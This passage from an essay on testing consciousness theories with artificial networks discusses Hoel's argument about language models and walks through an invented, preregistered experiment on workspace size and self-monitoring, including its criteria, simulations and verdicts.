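Hoel also extends the argument to theories about computation. Every function that a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory treats this program differently from a longer one with the same outputs, it must disagree with the inference from those outputs in at least one case. If it treats all such programs alike, its predictions depend only on the outputs. Theories about a system's computations therefore face the same dilemma as theories about its physical structure. The argument again assumes that the same outputs are equally good evidence of experience in both programs.

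The third step is also open to question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every prompt of exactly 100 tokens would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Such a table is possible only in principle, and a language model differs from it in ways researchers can measure. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, its answer about the number of legs changed. A theory could treat this kind of internal structure as relevant to consciousness, and Hoel would answer that the table's identical reports then count against the theory. The disagreement is again about whether to trust the table's reports.

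The last step assumes that a testable theory can capture the truth about consciousness. If none can, the lack of a testable theory on which language models are conscious doesn't show that they aren't. Hoel states this assumption openly and doesn't rule out conscious machines in general. Hoel proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, so the argument might not apply to a model that kept learning after its release. Even if the argument shows that language models have no experience, they could still monitor their own answers.

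### What a network can reveal about a theory of the brain

What a failure in an artificial network can refute depends on how general the theory's claim is.

| Claim | Result in a network that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every system with a workspace monitors itself | a network has a workspace but its monitoring is at chance |
| Only systems with a workspace monitor themselves | a network monitors itself without a workspace |
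| In the human brain, a workspace supports monitoring | none |

The second claim is already false for self-monitoring as defined here, since a separate network can predict an image classifier's errors without a workspace. The first is harder to refute, because its defender can deny that the network has a workspace. Phua similarly blamed the measure rather than the theory behind it when agents with a workspace had the lowest complexity scores in one experiment.

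A defender's other statements can limit such excuses. Dehaene and Naccache consider the anatomy of the workspace largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. On this view, Cogitate's results about the prefrontal cortex have little bearing on machines, but nobody can excuse a network's failure on the grounds that it lacks a prefrontal cortex. Dehaene and Naccache also note that language models lack the brain's self-sustaining loops, although successive layers, or the repeated production of tokens, might play a similar role. A defender could therefore call the layers an adequate substitute for loops if the model ignites, and blame the missing loops if it doesn't. To rule this out, the defender has to decide before the experiment whether a model without loops is a fair test.

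Even a well-designed network may not test integrated information theory. The theory is about physical cause and effect, so it applies to the computer's hardware and not to the network that the hardware simulates.

Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, the bridging assumption for an artificial network has a probability of only 20% and the measurement assumption has a probability of 95%. A failed prediction then lowers the probability of the theory from 60% to 55% and halves the probability of the bridging assumption to 10%. Most single failures in networks are probably of this kind, and they are better evidence about whether the network was a suitable model than about the brain. A researcher who wants the result to count against the theory should first show that the supposed workspace selects information, has a limited capacity and makes its contents available to the rest of the network.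 The theory's supporters should also agree, before the test, that these properties are enough.

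## How is a complete prediction written, from theory to verdict?

The original prediction was that a network with a large enough workspace will begin to monitor itself, and that its monitoring will lag behind its competence and then level off. Global workspace theory doesn't explain why any of this should happen, so a full test needs a theory that does. The theory, the networks and the results in this section are all invented.

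### The theory and the networks

Suppose a theory holds that a system can judge an answer only if its workspace holds both the answer and the evidence against it at once, and that the two take up equal room. Monitoring should then require a workspace twice as large as the answer alone needs, and room beyond that shouldn't help. Monitoring should also begin later in training than competence, because a network that is still guessing can't learn which evidence goes with its errors.

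To test this, an experimenter builds networks of four modules, each of which receives a quarter of a noisy image. Together, the modules decide which of two patterns the image contains and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They exchange information through a shared layer, the workspace, but each module also has a weak direct connection to both the decision and confidence outputs. Without these connections, a tiny workspace could keep information from reaching the confidence output, and the wiring would guarantee the result, as it did for Phua's agents. All networks learn their confidence from feedback about whether their answers were right.

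The test relies on three bridging assumptions:

- The shared layer is a workspace, and its number of units measures its capacity.
- The type-2 AUROC of the confidence output measures self-monitoring.
- A process begins when its score is halfway through its rise.

The experimenter trains 30 networks at each of nine workspace sizes, from 1 to 256 units in doublings. Each of these 270 networks is matched with a network that has no workspace but has larger modules, so that both have the same number of parameters. The experimenter then finds the two neighbouring sizes between which monitoring improves most, and trains 30 new networks at each of those sizes and at three sizes between them, a quarter of a doubling apart. The test of how steep the rise is leaves out the original networks at those two sizes, because they helped locate it.

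### The prediction in full

The prediction now has four clauses. The new fourth clause tests whether any benefit comes from the workspace rather than from extra parameters.

| Clause | Measure | Supported if |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | type-2 AUROC as workspace size increases | it rises by more than 0.10, with a 10–90% width below one doubling; a stepped model predicts held-out networks better than a smooth one; scores near the midpoint form two clusters |
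| Lag | onset of monitoring minus onset of competence, at 64 to 256 units | the average is between 500 and 5,000 training steps |
| Saturation | growth in type-2 AUROC per doubling, from 64 to 256 units | it is between −0.02 and 0.02, and scores are clearly below their ceiling |
| Workspace | type-2 AUROC minus that of matched networks, at 64 to 256 units | the difference is above 0.05 |

A numerical limit decides a clause only if the whole confidence interval is on one side of it. The interval is 90% for saturation and 95% for the other clauses. The dip test also refutes the threshold clause if it finds no sign of two clusters and would have detected them at least 95% of the time had they been there. All other results are undecided, including scores too close to the ceiling. Lag and saturation are also undecided if the rise isn't complete by 64 units.

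In the stepped model, every network is in either a low or a high state, and workspace size affects only the share in the high state. In the smooth model, networks of the same size scatter around one average, which follows a logistic curve. Both models can produce the same average curve, so the comparison depends on whether individual networks have intermediate scores. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn against using strawmen as rival models. The smooth model should therefore allow more scatter in the middle of the rise, which would occur if each network improved smoothly but at a different size.

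The experimenter fits both models to 20 of the 30 networks at each size and compares how probable each model makes the scores of the other 10. On average, the stepped model has to make each of these scores at least 1.1 times as probable as the other model does. A harder test would fit the models to the original nine sizes and predict the scores at the sizes in between. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) distinguishes this kind of test, which uses a new design, from ordinary cross-validation, which uses new data from the same design.

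The prediction also needs a rule for combining its clauses. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2020) gives an example from DeBruine's earlier work, which predicted that people would treat others more generously if their faces resembled their own. Participants trusted such people more but didn't repay their trust more often, and the original paper had not said whether one of these effects was enough to support the prediction. Here, the whole prediction is supported only if all four clauses are supported, and refuted if any clause is refuted. This rule makes mistaken support unlikely, but the risks of mistaken refutation add up. Four independent clauses with a 2.5% risk each would have a combined risk of almost 10%.

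Lakens and DeBruine recommend writing such rules so that a computer can apply them. Each criterion specifies a result, a comparison and a limit, such as "upper end of the interval for width, less than, 1", and a logical formula combines the criteria into a verdict. Running the rules on made-up data can reveal results for which the plan gives either no verdict or two verdicts.

### Separating monitoring from accuracy

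Networks with larger workspaces will probably answer more accurately, which by itself raises type-2 AUROC. Correcting for accuracy afterwards is possible but imperfect. Rahnev tested the ratio of type-2 AUROC to the value expected of an ideal observer and found it over-corrected by an average of 0.39 standard deviations between hard and easy conditions. According to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, subtracting d′ from meta-d′ corrects for accuracy much less well than dividing meta-d′ by d′.

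It is better to make accuracy equal. After training, the experimenter adjusts the noise in the images for each network until it answers 84% correctly, then tests it on 2,000 new images. Near this level, each additional percentage point of accuracy raises an ideal observer's type-2 AUROC by about 0.01. If accuracy rose by two points per doubling, that alone would raise the AUROC by about 0.02, which is the whole margin for saturation. The plan therefore requires average accuracy at every size to be within half a point of 84%. It excludes networks that can't reach 84% even on clear images. If more than three networks of one size are excluded for this reason, the clauses that depend on that size are undecided.

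Matching accuracy also lowers the ceiling on type-2 AUROC. An ideal observer who is right 84% of the time scores 0.80, so a plateau at 0.79 could mean the networks already use all the available evidence. "Clearly below the ceiling" here means that the confidence interval for the average at 256 units lies entirely below 0.77.

The experimenter can't match accuracy in this way for the lag, because competence must be free to rise during training. Instead, the experimenter computes both scores on the same images every 100 training steps. If an ideal observer's d′ rose steadily from 0 to 2 over 4,000 steps, accuracy would be halfway through its rise at about step 1,770 and type-2 AUROC at about step 1,850. Accuracy alone can therefore create a lag of about 80 steps, well below the minimum of 500.

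The networks should give their confidence as a decimal number. Type-2 AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, but Rahnev found that it rose by about half a standard deviation when human ratings were recoded to be higher. This can happen because recoding a short scale merges some of its levels.

### Where the limits come from

The textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* lists several ways to decide which effects are interesting. A researcher can ask what would matter in theory or practice, what the theory predicts, what related studies have found, or what the experiment could detect. The last is the weakest reason for choosing a limit, because it depends on how many networks the researcher has the resources to test.

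The limit of one doubling comes from the invented theory. If the answer and the evidence against it take up the same amount of room, doubling a workspace that holds only one of them makes room for both. If the evidence took up three times as much room as the answer, the limit would be two doublings.

The smallest difference in type-2 AUROC that counts is 0.05, though the theory doesn't imply this number. Suppose a network scores 0.70 and we replace a quarter of its confidence ratings with ratings from randomly chosen trials. Its advantage over chance falls by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, so its score becomes 0.65. For this network, a difference of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to making a quarter of its ratings meaningless, and 0.10 to half. The margin for saturation is 0.02 per doubling because growth at that rate adds up to 0.04 between 64 and 256 units, which is less than 0.05.

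Choosing how many networks to train requires pilot data. With an intact workspace, the type-2 AUROC of Phua's agents had a standard deviation of 0.18 in the analysis that scored error-free agents 0.50. If the new networks varied this much, 30 per size would give a 90% interval of about ±0.04 for growth per doubling. That is wider than the margin, so no result could support the saturation clause. To have a 90% chance of supporting the clause when the curve is truly flat, the study would need about 440 networks per size, or 13 if the standard deviation were 0.03.

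Some of the spread in scores among Phua's agents came from giving error-free agents a score of 0.50. Matching accuracy avoids this. Longer tests also help because they include more errors. Phua's tests of workspace capacity used 32 episodes per agent, which at 84% accuracy would include only about five errors, while a test of 2,000 images would include about 320. The rest of this example assumes that a pilot with separate networks found a standard deviation of 0.03.

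### Simulating the experiment first

Before training the networks for the test, the experimenter can find out how often the plan would give the wrong verdict:

1. Write one program that generates scores from the stepped model and another that generates them from the smooth model, with realistic noise.
2. Generate 10,000 complete experiments with each program, including the second round of networks.
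3. Run the planned analysis on every experiment and record the verdict.
4. Count how often the smooth process produces "supported", the stepped process produces "refuted", and either produces "undecided".

The first two counts are the error rates. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of human choices, arranges similar counts in a *confusion matrix*. For the data generated by each model, the matrix shows how often each of the models is selected as the best.

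The simulated processes should be hard to tell apart. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* used settings that made the predictions of two rival models as similar as possible, with a correlation of 0.94, to keep its check conservative. Here, the smooth process should rise over exactly one doubling, the narrowest width the prediction excludes, and its networks should vary most in the middle of the rise.

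For the saturation clause, a formula gives the same answer as a simulation. With 30 networks per size and a standard deviation of 0.03, the chances of each verdict are as follows.

| True growth per doubling | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | over 99% | 82% | 5% | under 1% |
| Undecided | under 1% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| Refuted | under 1% | under 1% | 5% | 82% |

The dip test and the comparison on held-out networks have no such simple formula, and simulating them would reveal weaknesses in the design. For example, if monitoring rises between 16 and 32 units with a width of 0.6 doublings, only one or two of the 60 original networks at those sizes will be in the less common state, so the second round is necessary.

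The other weakness is that, with 30 networks, the dip test usually misses the smaller cluster if it contains fewer than about six. If the transition is very abrupt, all networks may be low at one size and high at the next, so no size would show two clusters. The plan should allow another round with sizes closer together, and leave the clause undecided if no size falls inside the transition.

An experiment can also be large enough to detect an effect and still end without a verdict, as *Simulation-based power analyses for the smallest effect size of interest* explains for tests that involve a smallest effect. Suppose the lag varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1,200 steps. With the 90 networks at the three largest sizes, the prediction has a 97% chance of being supported if the true lag is 1,000 steps, but only a 34% chance if it is 700. *Ready to ROC* provides a tutorial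 and an R package for similar calculations with AUROC.

The experimenter then preregisters the criteria, the analysis program and the simulations. Rubin (2025) describes the view that preregistration is meant to let others judge how well a test could have exposed a false hypothesis. Publishing the error rates with the plan makes that judgment much easier.

### The results and the verdict

Suppose the first round gives these average type-2 AUROCs.

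| Workspace units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a workspace | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Matched, without | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The biggest increase is between 16 and 32 units, so the experimenter trains new networks in that range. Their scores cluster around 0.52 and 0.70.

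| Workspace units | 16 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the upper cluster, out of 30 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 26 | 29 |
| Average type-2 AUROC | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A logistic curve fitted to these results has a 10–90% width of 0.61 doublings. At the three largest sizes, monitoring begins an average of 700 steps after competence. The program then compares the confidence intervals with the limits.

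| Clause | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | rise of 0.17 to 0.19; width of 0.48 to 0.86 doublings; held-out scores 1.3 to 1.6 times as probable under the stepped model; dip test rejects a single cluster at 23 units | supported |
| Lag | 450 to 950 steps | undecided |
| Saturation | growth of 0.002 to 0.014 per doubling; average at 256 units of 0.70 to 0.73 | supported |
| Workspace | advantage of 0.09 to 0.11 | supported |
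| Whole prediction | three clauses supported, one undecided | undecided |

The lag is clearly above zero, so it would have counted as a success under the original wording, "trail". It doesn't under the precise version, because the true lag could be shorter than 500 steps. Growth after 64 units is also significantly above zero, but too small to count against saturation.

The average could also hide a change in the share of successful networks. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which average accuracy fell because a smaller share of models succeeded, although the average among successful models did not fall. In the invented results, all networks with 64 or more units are in the upper cluster, so a changing share can't explain the plateau.

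Now change one number, the average lag, and leave everything else the same.

| Average lag | 95% interval | Lag clause | Whole prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | −50 to 450 | refuted | refuted |
| 700 steps | 450 to 950 | undecided | undecided |
| 900 steps | 650 to 1,150 | supported | supported |

Suppose the average lag is 700 steps but the interval includes 500. Training more networks until the interval lies entirely above 500 would give the experimenter more than one chance to succeed by luck. A new experiment with a fixed number of networks avoids this. If the true lag is 700 steps, about 280 networks would give it an 80% chance of success.

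### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

No theory could explain why a lag of 501 steps should count and one of 499 should not, so a critic could say that the experimenter should report the estimates and their uncertainty without verdicts. Many statisticians make a similar complaint about dividing results into significant and non-significant. Tunç, Tunç and Lakens, in *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims*, reply that yes-or-no claims based on continuous statistics are useful in science, both for gaining knowledge and in practice.

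A cut-off is useful mainly because it allows a prediction to fail. A limit of 400 or 600 steps would have done this too, if the experimenter had chosen it in advance. Because the choice is partly arbitrary, the experimenter should report the intervals and show which other limits would have changed the verdict.

| Limit | Value chosen | Verdict with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Largest width | 1 doubling | supported above 0.86, undecided from 0.48 to 0.86, refuted below 0.48 |
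| Smallest lag | 500 steps | supported below 450, undecided from 450 to 950, refuted above 950 |
| Largest growth per doubling | 0.02 | supported above 0.014, undecided from 0.002 to 0.014, refuted below 0.002 |
| Smallest advantage over matched networks | 0.05 | supported below 0.09, undecided from 0.09 to 0.11, refuted above 0.11 |

The advantage over matched networks would pass with any limit up to 0.09, so someone who thinks 0.05 is too lenient could raise it that far and reach the same verdict. The verdict on the lag depends more on the chosen limit, because 400 steps would have changed it from "undecided" to "supported". A critic could reasonably argue for 400 on the grounds that accuracy creates a false lag of only about 80 steps and checkpoints are 100 steps apart. That would be a good reason to use 400 in the next experiment, but the verdict on this one remains "undecided".
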